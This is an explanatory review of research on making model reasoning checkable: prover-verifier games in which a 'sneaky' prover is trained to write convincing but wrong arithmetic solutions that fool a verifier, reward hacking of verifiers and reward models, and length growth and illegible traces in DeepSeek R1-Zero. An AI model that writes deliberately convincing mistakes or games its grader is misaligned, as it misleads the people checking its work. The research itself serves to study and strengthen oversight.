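The researchers tried three rewards for the prover, and chose one they call Signed Relative Convincingness for their main results. The prover writes a batch of solutions to a problem in one role. The verifier scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the batch's average from each score to get a relative score V′. The reward is then

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role;
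- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the answer is correct.

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The table shows their rewards in the helpful role and the rewards they would get in the sneaky role.

| Final answer | Score | Relative score V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
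|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct solution with a score of 0 earns −1, while the fairly convincing wrong solution earns −0.5. A grader that checked only the answer would have given the correct solution full marks. Here it does as badly as the wrong solution at the bottom of the table, because neither convinced the verifier.

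This directly discourages solutions like the initial model's two sentences about Shawna's father. If the verifier finds a bare "3² = 9" less convincing than the prover's other attempts, the prover loses reward even though its answer is correct. The verifier may well find it less convincing, since the line gives it so little to check. This explanation is an inference from the design, since the reward has no term for length. If a verifier preferred short solutions, the same formula would make solutions shorter.

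Training continues to reward the prover for being convincing after it has learned to get the answers right. If all four solutions in the table were correct, their rewards in the helpful role would be 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1, so the two least convincing solutions would still get negative rewards.

The helpful prover can still receive its largest penalty for a solution that is convincing but wrong. A wrong solution that scores 3 above the average earns −3. But a wrong solution with a relative score of up to 1 is penalized less than a correct one that fails to convince, which breaks the theorem's first condition. Kirchner and colleagues broke this condition on purpose so that the prover would prioritize convincing the verifier over fitting its role, and they report that this helped training converge.

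### Why the prover also has to write convincing mistakes

A reward for convincing the verifier is only as reliable as the verifier. In round 0, the verifier is trained only on solutions by the initial model, whose mistakes are accidental, and it can learn to recognize those mistakes without learning to check arithmetic in general. Late in that round, a solution to a problem about a student who takes three exams in three hours earned a high score. It works through the problem in orderly sentences but contains three arithmetic errors: 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33.

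The sneaky role exists to expose such weaknesses. In each round, the sneaky prover finds incorrect solutions that the current verifier scores highly, and the next verifier is trained on them. The helpful prover could not produce enough of these solutions, because it makes fewer mistakes as training continues. A verifier trained on these attacks should be less likely to give a solution a high score just for orderly sentences, so the helpful prover then needs more than orderly sentences to score well.

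In the main run, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds before its incorrect solutions became convincing, but it shared its weights with the helpful prover, which might have held it back. This sharing may also explain why the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that had only the sneaky role or that simply pursued a high score. These also took longer to fool the later verifiers. Some attackers still succeeded against the main run's small verifier until round 4, and the researchers note that no set of attacks can show that a verifier resists every possible attack.

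They also tested whether the verifier could pick out the helpful prover's correct solutions. For each problem, they assembled equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. The equal numbers kept the verifier from gaining an advantage just because the prover was right more often. Verifiers from later rounds still did better.

The verifier reads each solution alone and is not told which role produced it. In debate, another proposal, two models argue for different answers before the same judge. Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to consultancy, in which the judge hears from one adviser who may or may not be honest, and they cite a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which people judged better after a debate. Judging one solution at a time is probably harder, but people who ask a model for help are usually in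 that position.

### When style gives the sneaky prover away

If the helpful and sneaky provers write in different styles, the verifier can do well by identifying which role produced a solution, without checking whether it is correct. This is because much of the verifier's training data after round 0 comes from provers with assigned roles, and most of the helpful solutions are correct while most of the sneaky ones are incorrect.

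If the helpful prover always wrote "First, let us find" and the sneaky prover always wrote "We are given that", a verifier could learn to reject every solution containing the second phrase. Its loss would be low, but it would be no better at checking arithmetic, and the sneaky prover could fool it in the next round by changing the phrase. This kind of "tell", which worried Anil and colleagues, would also harm the helpful prover, because its reward would depend on its opening phrase instead of its explanation.

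To measure the problem, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, repeating this for versions of the prover saved every 400 training steps. Its score was how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the end of the first round, the score was close to 1, so surface features alone were enough to tell the roles apart. The score stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round.

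The researchers suspect that a verifier learns little from solutions that are this easy to tell apart. They did not test this, for example by deliberately giving the two roles different styles and comparing the verifiers. Their evidence is that training went better under the reward that made the roles harder to tell apart, but the rewards also differed in other ways.

### Two other rewards

A reward called Correctness-Gated Convincingness kept the roles separate. A solution receives its verifier score if it fits the role and a fixed penalty of −2 if it doesn't. In the helpful role, the four solutions in the table would receive 2, −2, 0 and −2. The unconvincing correct solution now scores higher than the convincing wrong one, as the theorem requires.

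The reward that meets the theorem's condition worked less well than the one that breaks it. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, as intended, but its solutions became convincing more slowly. The number of training steps it needed to match the helpful prover's scores fell between rounds 1 and 3, although a stronger verifier should have raised it, and began to rise only from round 5. The small classifier could still easily tell the roles apart at every stage. Kirchner and colleagues think that each role quickly settled into its own style because the heavy penalty made getting the answer right, or wrong, more important than convincing the verifier.

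The researchers had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the main reward and reused it for this one, so the comparison was not quite even. They say this reward might have worked with more rounds or different settings. Since training had gone badly, they didn't ask people to judge the solutions.

The last reward was the verifier's score alone, with no roles and no check on the answer. The four solutions would earn 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the prover would gain by making the second one more convincing without correcting its wrong answer. The researchers call this scheme iterative Goodharting, after an observation usually credited to the economist Charles Goodhart that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Ordinary RLHF has the same structure, with a reward model in place of the verifier.

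The researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, when it was plainly exploiting the verifier's mistakes. They then took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of the round, added them to the verifier's training data and started another round. Because the same prover wrote both kinds of solution, style was a less reliable clue to which were correct.

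The verifier became harder to exploit. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to collapse, and the verifier became better at picking correct solutions from an evenly balanced set. Its resistance to attackers trained with the other two rewards improved only in some cases. In a small pilot study that the researchers consider flawed, people shown solutions from three successive rounds judged the later ones no more accurately than the earlier ones.

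## 2024: how the solutions changed and whether people could check them

The initial model solved the problem about Shawna's father in 22 words, counting each equation as one word and including the answer line. The helpful prover used 91 words after one round of training against the verifier and 70 after five rounds. OpenAI published the three solutions together, and all end in the correct answer, 45.

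| | Initial model | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliya's age | Missing | 3 years old | 3 years old |
| Shawna's age compared with Aliya's | Missing | Three times as old | Three times as old |
| Shawna's age | 3² = 9 | 3 times 3, or 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| The father's age compared with Shawna's | Missing | Five times as old | Five times as old |
| The father's age | 9 × 5 = 45 | 5 times 9, or 5 × 9 = 45 | 5 × 9 = 45, repeated in a closing sentence |
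| Words | 22 | 91 | 70 |

### What the extra words add

The trained provers restate each fact from the problem just before using it. The round 1 solution gives Aliya's age and then the fact that Shawna is three times as old before multiplying 3 by 3. A reader can check both 3s against the problem and see that one is an age and the other is a multiplier, which the initial solution's "3²" didn't show.

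Some of the added words help the reader less. The round 1 solution uses 18 words for phrases such as "From the problem description, we know that", and it writes each multiplication first in words and then in figures. The round 5 solution keeps only three of those 18 words and writes each multiplication once. It is about a quarter shorter but still includes every fact and calculation in the table.

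The sneaky prover may explain why this preamble shrank, though this is only a guess from the training design and the samples. In round 1, its solution to the same problem has the same first two steps as the helpful prover's, word for word, but makes a mistake in the last step. A verifier trained on both solutions would learn that the opening phrases don't indicate whether the answer is right, so later provers would get little reward for writing them. Each new prover also starts from the terse initial model, so it wouldn't inherit the preamble from earlier provers.

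Kirchner and colleagues report how accuracy and verifier scores changed during this training, but not how average solution length did. The evidence that solutions first grew and then shrank therefore comes from a few samples chosen for display. The initial model also had a different prompt, which may account for some of the growth. The trained provers all used the same prompt, so it can't explain why the solutions got shorter between rounds 1 and 5. That change could be due to chance, since a model words its solution differently each time.

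### Rewarding only the answer also made solutions longer

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same initial model with an answer grader instead of the verifier. They kept the learning algorithm and the small penalty for moving away from the initial model.

This prover became the most accurate of the three, and its solutions grew longer. It began to solve each problem in several ways within a single solution. Later in training, its text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length the researchers allowed, and a solution cut off before its answer received no credit.

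The researchers didn't test why the prover repeated its work, but there is a plausible reason. Suppose one attempt at a problem goes wrong 20% of the time. If a model makes three independent attempts and takes the answer that at least two of them agree on, it goes wrong only about 10% of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Attempts within one text are not really independent, because the model can read the earlier ones as it writes the later ones, so the true benefit is probably smaller. But an answer grader rewards any benefit and does not penalize the model for making the text harder to follow.

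Both kinds of training made solutions longer. The round 1 solution about Shawna uses more words for each calculation to explain where the numbers come from, while the answer-trained prover added more calculations. Someone checking that prover's work has to decide which of several attempts produced the answer and whether a mistake in one of the others matters.

### The timed test with people

To find out whether people could follow these solutions, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions to GSM8K test problems were correct. The solutions came from the initial model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from the answer-trained prover after 3,000 and 7,000 steps.

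The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. The researchers instructed them to judge the whole solution, overlook clumsy language, and guess if they ran out of time. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each source, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. To limit learning and fatigue, the researchers capped each person's work at four hours and didn't tell them which judgments were right. They excluded four people whose results were indistinguishable from chance, and collected 15,983 judgments in all.

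In one of the tasks that contractors had 45 seconds to check, a container holds a frog, a beetle, a toad, a snake and a bird. The problem gives the frog's weight and describes how the other weights relate to it. The solution works out each animal's weight in turn, lists all five again, and adds them to the container's weight to get 260 pounds, which is correct. It also contains the statement "the pink frog is a green toad", the kind of language error that the contractors were supposed to forgive.

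People judged the initial model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate on the answer-trained prover's solutions. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the prover's highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. The decline was steepest on problems the prover could not solve reliably, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

Training against the verifier made the helpful prover more accurate, and by the end people judged its solutions about as well as the initial model's. They had become faster and more accurate at judging from round to round, so the solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to judge than the initial ones, even though the round 1 sample about Shawna has four times as many words as the initial one and supplies all the facts it left out. The "improved legibility" in the paper's title refers to the gain across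 rounds and the advantage over the answer-trained prover, not to a gain over the initial model's short solutions.

### Why the short solutions were already easy to judge

The contractors could probably solve many of these problems themselves. Someone who works out in a few seconds that Shawna's father is 45 only has to compare that number with the solution's last line, so missing steps hardly matter. Kirchner and colleagues always showed people a full solution, so we can't tell from their results how much the steps helped and how much people could work out alone.

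In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition problems. Each student saw eight answers with no explanation and eight with one. The students were right about 83.6% of the unexplained answers and 80.9% of the explained ones. With about 150 judgments in each group, this difference is too small to show that the explanations did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped.

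Explanations did help weaker readers. Zhu and colleagues gave the same 40 answers to three language models, which had to judge them without writing any reasoning first. On average, the models judged 55.0% of the answers correctly without an explanation, little better than chance, and 84.8% with one. The small verifier in the 2024 experiment was probably more like these models than like the students.

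This suggests another way to interpret the timed test. When readers can solve a problem themselves, their accuracy may depend less on how much a solution explains than on how much it slows them down. The initial model's 22 words take little time to read, while several tangled attempts at the same problem can use up most of the 45 seconds.

The choice of problems may also have affected the comparison. The researchers drew 128 solutions to each problem from each prover and tried to keep one correct and one incorrect. For about a third of the problems in each round, all 128 were right or all were wrong, so they dropped those problems. A more accurate prover makes mistakes on fewer problems, and those are probably harder for people too. This could explain some of the trouble people had checking the answer-trained prover's solutions. It would also have made the helpful prover's solutions harder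 to check in later rounds, which makes the improvement there more convincing.

The scoring may also have disadvantaged the answer-trained prover. The rest of the experiment counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. If the timed test used the same rule, a contractor who followed the instructions and rejected a muddled solution for a false step would have been marked wrong whenever the final answer was right.

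### The accuracy lost

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained on answers alone, and the difference is called the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved on the initial model half as much as the answer-trained one did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the answer-trained one, a tax of 20 percentage points. If these rounded figures are right, the initial model solved about 40% of the problems.

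The size of the tax depends on when each kind of training stops. Each round of the main run ended once the sneaky prover had become convincing enough, and by then the helpful prover's accuracy was often falling. The answer-trained prover ran for a fixed number of steps. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped it earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, but they knew of no principled way to decide when. A fairer comparison would measure the two methods' readability at the same accuracy, or their accuracy at the same readability.

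The researchers also think they may have overstated the tax. The helpful prover had to solve the problem and explain it to the verifier in the same text, so it couldn't try a second method without making its explanation more confusing. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. Other researchers attempted this in 2026.

### How strong the verifier should be

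Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of other sizes. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth of the prover's compute, as in the main run, and about a sixtieth. It failed with both smaller and larger verifiers, but in different ways.

When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. One solution to the Shawna problem opens with many sentences about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations" without defining any. It then turns the ages into dollars, calculates 3 × 5 as 190, and adds 300 and 190 to get 385, which it gives as its answer. The researchers suspect that such a small model may be unable to check a solution. If it can't distinguish 3 × 5 = 15 from 3 × 5 = 190, the prover can gain more reward by adding phrases that raise the verifier's score than by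 getting the arithmetic right.

Training against a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers suggest that the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes when the two models are so similar. A strong verifier may also follow steps that a person can't, so the prover has less need to spell them out. The experiment did not test this second explanation, which is inferred from what weaker readers need.

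These findings are less certain than the main result. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the thousandth-size verifier and reused it for the others. They say better settings might have improved the results at the extremes of verifier size. The main timed test also covered only the thousandth-size verifier, and the human data for the equal-size one come from an earlier pilot with a flawed design.

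Training against the verifier that is hardest to fool may not produce the most readable text. Provers trained only to write convincing wrong solutions still fooled the verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute in some later rounds. Against a verifier with one hundredth of the prover's compute, none succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 training steps. Nobody measured whether people found the solutions written for that stronger verifier easier or harder to check.

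### Mistakes written to be convincing

The sneaky prover's early solutions could be absurd and still score well. In one problem from early in round 1, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, so he has 48 left. The solution spends several paragraphs on the meaning of "lemonade", Alex's possible motives and the relatives of women who sell lemonade, and never gives the number of glasses left.

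Later mistakes were often confined to one step. In the round 1 solution about Shawna's father, everything is correct until 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, all the arithmetic is right, but the solution multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader who checked only the multiplications would accept this solution. To find the error, the reader has to compare "3 × 5" with the previous sentence, which gives Shawna's age as three times Aliya's.

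In a problem about painting an apartment, one arithmetic error makes the final answer wrong. The rooms cover 1,150 square feet and a gallon of paint covers 400, so Tom and Jerry need 2.875 gallons and must buy three. At 50 dollars a gallon, each of them pays 75 dollars. The sneaky solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, and every later line follows correctly from the one before. It rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each of them pays 100 dollars.

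To measure this change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The lowest rating within a sneaky solution stayed very low throughout training, so GPT-4 could still find a bad portion. The average rating rose over the rounds, which means the rest of the solution was becoming sounder.

Some late solutions were still crude. In another problem from round 3, Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28, and each tree gives him 75 pieces of firewood. The question is how many trees he needs to cut down. The high-scoring solution gives November 11 days, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, multiplies by 5 to get 70 logs, and divides 70 by 75 to get about 16.7. Its final answer is 17 trees, but the correct answer is 8.

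People also found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, but this result comes from the flawed pilot. Ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy started fairly high and fell from round to round. Practice could have hidden some of the added difficulty, but tiredness or boredom alone could also have caused the decline. Showing the rounds in random order, as the main test did, would have removed this problem.

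The main timed test included no sneaky solutions. Its incorrect solutions were accidental mistakes by provers meant to give correct ones. The test therefore shows that people can catch such mistakes in the helpful prover's solutions, but it gives much less evidence about whether they would catch mistakes designed to fool them. Soundness requires the verifier to reject both kinds, and only the pilot tested human readers on the second kind.

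### What a checkable solution contained

The samples suggest what a small verifier needed to see in a solution to a school arithmetic problem:

- **The facts it uses.** Each fact from the problem appears next to the step that depends on it.
- **A name for every quantity.** The reader knows that 9 is Shawna's age and 45 is her father's.
- **The operation and its result.** "5 × 9 = 45" lets the reader redo the step, while "45" alone does not.
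- **An order the reader can follow.** Each step uses only the problem and results already on the page.
- **One line of reasoning.** The solution reaches its answer once, without competing attempts.
- **A final answer that matches the last step.** The reader doesn't have to guess which number counts.

These features make mistakes easier to find. Readers can see the error in 5 × 9 = 36 because the solution writes out the operation, and they can see the wrong multiplier in round 3 because the solution restates the relation between the ages. But the painting solution has all six features and is still wrong, so the features help only readers who check each step.

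The experiment also didn't vary the features one at a time, so it can't show which of them the verifier or the human readers relied on. Some of what a trained prover writes may not be useful, such as the preamble that faded between rounds 1 and 5.

Later evidence suggests that tidying an explanation does not have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues had a language model rewrite GSM8K explanations from three models as numbered steps, in more formal prose, and in simpler language with the redundancy removed. They then tested how well other language models could judge the answers, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers and to cases that were easy and hard to judge without an explanation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every style lowered the score for every model. The simpler style lowered it most, by 0.058 to 0.080. Some of the redundancy removed may have been the kind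 of restatement that the 2024 provers learned to add, but the study did not check this.

A fourth kind of rewriting did help. The rewriting model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem, then marked where they disagreed. This raised the GSM8K scores by 0.027 to 0.083, mostly because the raters caught more wrong answers. Unlike the style changes, it gave the reader information missing from the original explanation.

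### One easy dataset with known answers

All the 2024 training used GSM8K problems and synthetic ones like them. Kirchner and colleagues describe the dataset as relatively easy and its solutions as quite standardized. Such problems suit the pattern in the Shawna solution, where each step is a fact followed by a calculation. A long proof may depend on an idea that restating doesn't make obvious, and a reader may need to know why the writer chose one approach over another. The researchers wanted to try harder mathematics and programming next.

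The initial model's light tuning on mathematics may also have given it a head start. When the researchers repeated the training with a model without this tuning, the accuracies and verifier scores changed in a similar way. They did not report testing whether people could read the resulting solutions.

The method also needs known answers, both to label solutions for the verifier and to decide whether each prover has done what its role requires. Many questions people want a model to answer have no agreed answer to train on. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a prover trained to be clear where answers are known will stay clear where they are not, but they had only one dataset and could not test this. Some judgments are also hard to explain in words. For instance, most people can recognize a friend's face but would struggle to write down steps that a stranger could use to confirm who it is.

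The 45-second time limit also matters, because it is realistic for someone skimming a chatbot's reply but not for an engineer or a referee whose job is to find errors. The researchers ultimately hope to help people check the work of models more capable than the people checking, but the contractors were checking school arithmetic that most of them could probably have done themselves.

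## 2025: rewarding only the final answer made reasoning longer and harder to read

In the 2024 experiment, the prover trained with an answer grader served only as a comparison, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero mainly with the same kind of reward, on much harder problems in mathematics, programming and logic.

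The developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to continue text but not to answer questions. They skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate human solutions because they suspected that human reasoning habits would limit what it could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* also says that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking. The developers avoided trained reward models for these problems because they had seen models learn to exploit such reward models.

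### How R1-Zero's responses grew

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer throughout, and it eventually generated hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens per problem.

In some of the added text, the model reconsidered its earlier reasoning. The developers counted ten words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

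At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Response length and accuracy both jumped, so the old limit had probably been cutting off responses that would have reached the right answer.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of the base model's training text. After the trace, the model gave only its final answer, so anyone who wanted an explanation had to read the trace.

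The reward didn't discourage switching languages. The penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model did little to prevent it either, because the developers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps. Each new copy included any habits the model had recently picked up, so the penalty could slow a drift in style but didn't keep the model writing like the base model.

### Making R1's reasoning readable

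For R1, the developers began with a few thousand readable examples. They sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The developers also instructed DeepSeek-V3 to translate mixed-language traces into the language of the question and to write a worked solution from each trace without adding steps.

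One of the later training examples shows how the trace and the worked solution differ. The problem leads to finding the positive whole number n that makes √(n⁴ + 289) a whole number. The trace starts with a geometric picture, switches to calculus, and reaches the formula. After a comment that the result seems too simple, it goes back over the derivation in five numbered points and then gets n = 12. The worked solution gives the derivation once, without the doubts or the check.

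DeepSeek's developers chose R1's conversational style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", which the developers thought users would find more engaging. They warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects engineering choices rather than humanlike thought.

During reinforcement learning, R1's reward also included the bonus mentioned earlier for words in the target language. Ignoring the format reward, a correct answer to an English question would earn 1.6 if its trace were 60% English, while a wrong answer with an entirely English trace would earn 1. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the words make sense together, so an incoherent trace written entirely in English would receive the full bonus.

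To measure the effect of this bonus, the developers trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the bonus, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed stable, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and accuracy in programming was slightly lower.

The accuracy of the full-size models varied much more between stages. In the table below, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and CNMO 2024 is a Chinese mathematics competition.

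| Accuracy (%) | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language bonus | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The fall from 77.9% to 59.0% is a misleading measure of how much readability reduces performance, because the two models were at different stages of training. R1-Zero had completed its reinforcement learning. The developers made the second model by training the base model on the readable examples, and it had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They attribute its weaker reasoning to the small number of examples.

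The final R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and much better on programming, but was 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA Diamond. Because R1 also went through other kinds of training, these gaps can't be attributed to readability alone. The test on the smaller model isolates the language bonus, which reduced performance only slightly.

Neither measure made every trace readable. Before the next stage of training, the developers still described some of the model's output as chaotic, and they filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

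### Did harder problems need more working?

*DeepSeek-R1* says R1-Zero's responses grew because the model learned to think for longer, since this helped it solve problems. If so, harder problems should get longer responses, and the extra length should come with better accuracy.

The final R1 uses more tokens on harder problems. It uses fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8% of these problems, using an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o, which answers without a long trace, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

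The amount of text alone doesn't explain the difference. When the developers had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The 64 attempts were independent, so none could correct or build on another, while later parts of a single trace can correct or build on earlier ones.

However, training can lengthen responses without improving them. In DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models, responses grew longer and became repetitive, but accuracy on AIME did not improve meaningfully.

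Reflection in a trace isn't clear evidence of better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its responses with these phrases were not necessarily more accurate.

### A lighter penalty for long wrong answers

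Liu and colleagues propose that the training formula caused some of the growth in length. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives right answers a positive value and wrong ones a negative value. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyze, the formula also divides each output's contribution by its length.

Suppose a wrong answer has a value of −1 and a right answer has a value of +1. The weight on each token is then as follows:

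| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Right answer | +0.01 | +0.001 |

Each token of the short wrong answer gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one, so training discourages short wrong answers more than long ones. It also encourages short right answers more than long ones. If this account is correct, wrong answers in particular should get longer.

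The two effects pull in opposite directions. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that the pull towards length is stronger on hard problems, because more of the outputs are wrong, and that it lasts until the model can solve most of those problems. But in the earlier example with 4 right answers out of 16, the values of the right answers add up to about +6.9 and those of the wrong answers to about −6.9. Which effect is stronger therefore depends on how long the right and wrong answers are, as well as on how many are wrong.

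Experiments suggest that training on wrong answers contributes to longer responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method. The model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than the one trained only on right answers.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to problems the model almost always solves or almost always fails. The standard deviation is 0.5 when 8 of 16 outputs are right and about 0.24 when only 1 is right, so the second problem counts about twice as much.

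Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They report that wrong answers stopped getting longer and that the model's reasoning performance did not drop. This is good evidence that the original formula had been lengthening wrong answers in their experiments.

They found the same division by length in several popular open-source implementations of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), though the PPO formula doesn't include this step. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

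It is less clear how much this explains R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, but it treats each output as a single unit, so it doesn't show how the developers' code combined the individual tokens.

By 2026, the corrected formula was a standard fix for this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it when a model's responses keep getting longer without becoming more accurate. *λ-GRPO* (2025), however, says that such corrections only partly reduce the bias towards length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same pattern in accuracy under the original and corrected formulas. The division may therefore affect length more than it affects what a model can solve.

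### A penalty for stopping

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree that wrong answers drive the growth in response length but think Liu and colleagues explain it too simply. A longer response has a larger divisor, but the sum being divided also includes more tokens, so the result doesn't necessarily shrink.

Their own argument about GRPO concerns the token that ends a response. The update makes the model less likely to stop where a wrong response ended and more likely to stop where a right one did. This would happen even without the division by length, so Dr. GRPO might not remove all of the pressure towards longer responses. But the same update also lowers the probability of every other token in a wrong response, including those that made it long. The argument doesn't establish how large the effect on stopping is.

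Their analysis of PPO is more specific. PPO passes the final verdict back to earlier tokens in shrinking amounts, controlled by a setting called λ. At the common value of 0.95, a token 10 places before the end receives about 60% of the verdict, and one 100 places before the end receives less than 1%. These shares add up to about 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, however long the response is. Averaging over the whole response then spreads a fixed amount of signal over more tokens. If the algorithm's predictions of the reward change little from one token to the next, the average loss is roughly proportional to

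−R / (T × (1 − λ)),

where T is the number of tokens and R is the final reward minus what the algorithm already expected. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, this comes to 10/T, which is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. Training tries to make the loss small, so it favors the longer wrong answer. For a right answer the sign is reversed, and the shorter one has the better loss.

Fatemi and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs. They trained it with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. As training continued, the loss fell and the responses grew longer. Since no response was correct, the model could not have been learning that longer reasoning leads to right answers.

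The experiment shows that responses can get longer without any benefit, but it used one small model and four problems. It also used PPO, whereas DeepSeek used GRPO for R1-Zero. When every output in a GRPO group is wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. Fatemi and colleagues also tested this case and found that the shortest responses collapsed.

They also point out that right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. On a set of competition problems, answers from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs averaged 3,204 tokens when right and 10,436 when wrong. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the averages were 529 and 1,107. Hard problems tend to produce longer responses that are more often wrong, so this doesn't show that extra length causes mistakes. A fairer comparison would use right and wrong answers to the same problem.

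The accounts make different predictions:

| Explanation | When responses should grow | What should stop the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems need more working | When longer working leads to more right answers | Problems the model can solve briefly |
| Liu and colleagues: division by length | When the model is often wrong, mainly in its wrong answers | Removing the division |
| Fatemi and colleagues: the loss after wrong answers | When the model is often wrong, even if more working doesn't help | Problems the model solves at least sometimes |

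These explanations can all be partly right. R1-Zero's gains on AIME came with longer working, and some of that working was probably necessary. The results with Dr. GRPO and the four unsolved problems suggest that the formula can add length beyond what the problems require. None of these experiments measured how much each cause contributed to the increase in R1-Zero's length.

### Text that stopped making sense

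Some traces were hard to read because they were partly nonsense as well as long. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond questions, removing the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's outputs.

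Jose cut each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade each chunk, with higher scores for less legible text. In R1's traces for a chemistry question, a chunk that scored 1 is ordinary English. A chunk that scored 5 includes the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D", with a composer's name in place of a chemical term. A chunk that scored 8 includes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts" and then gives the final answer among more unrelated words.

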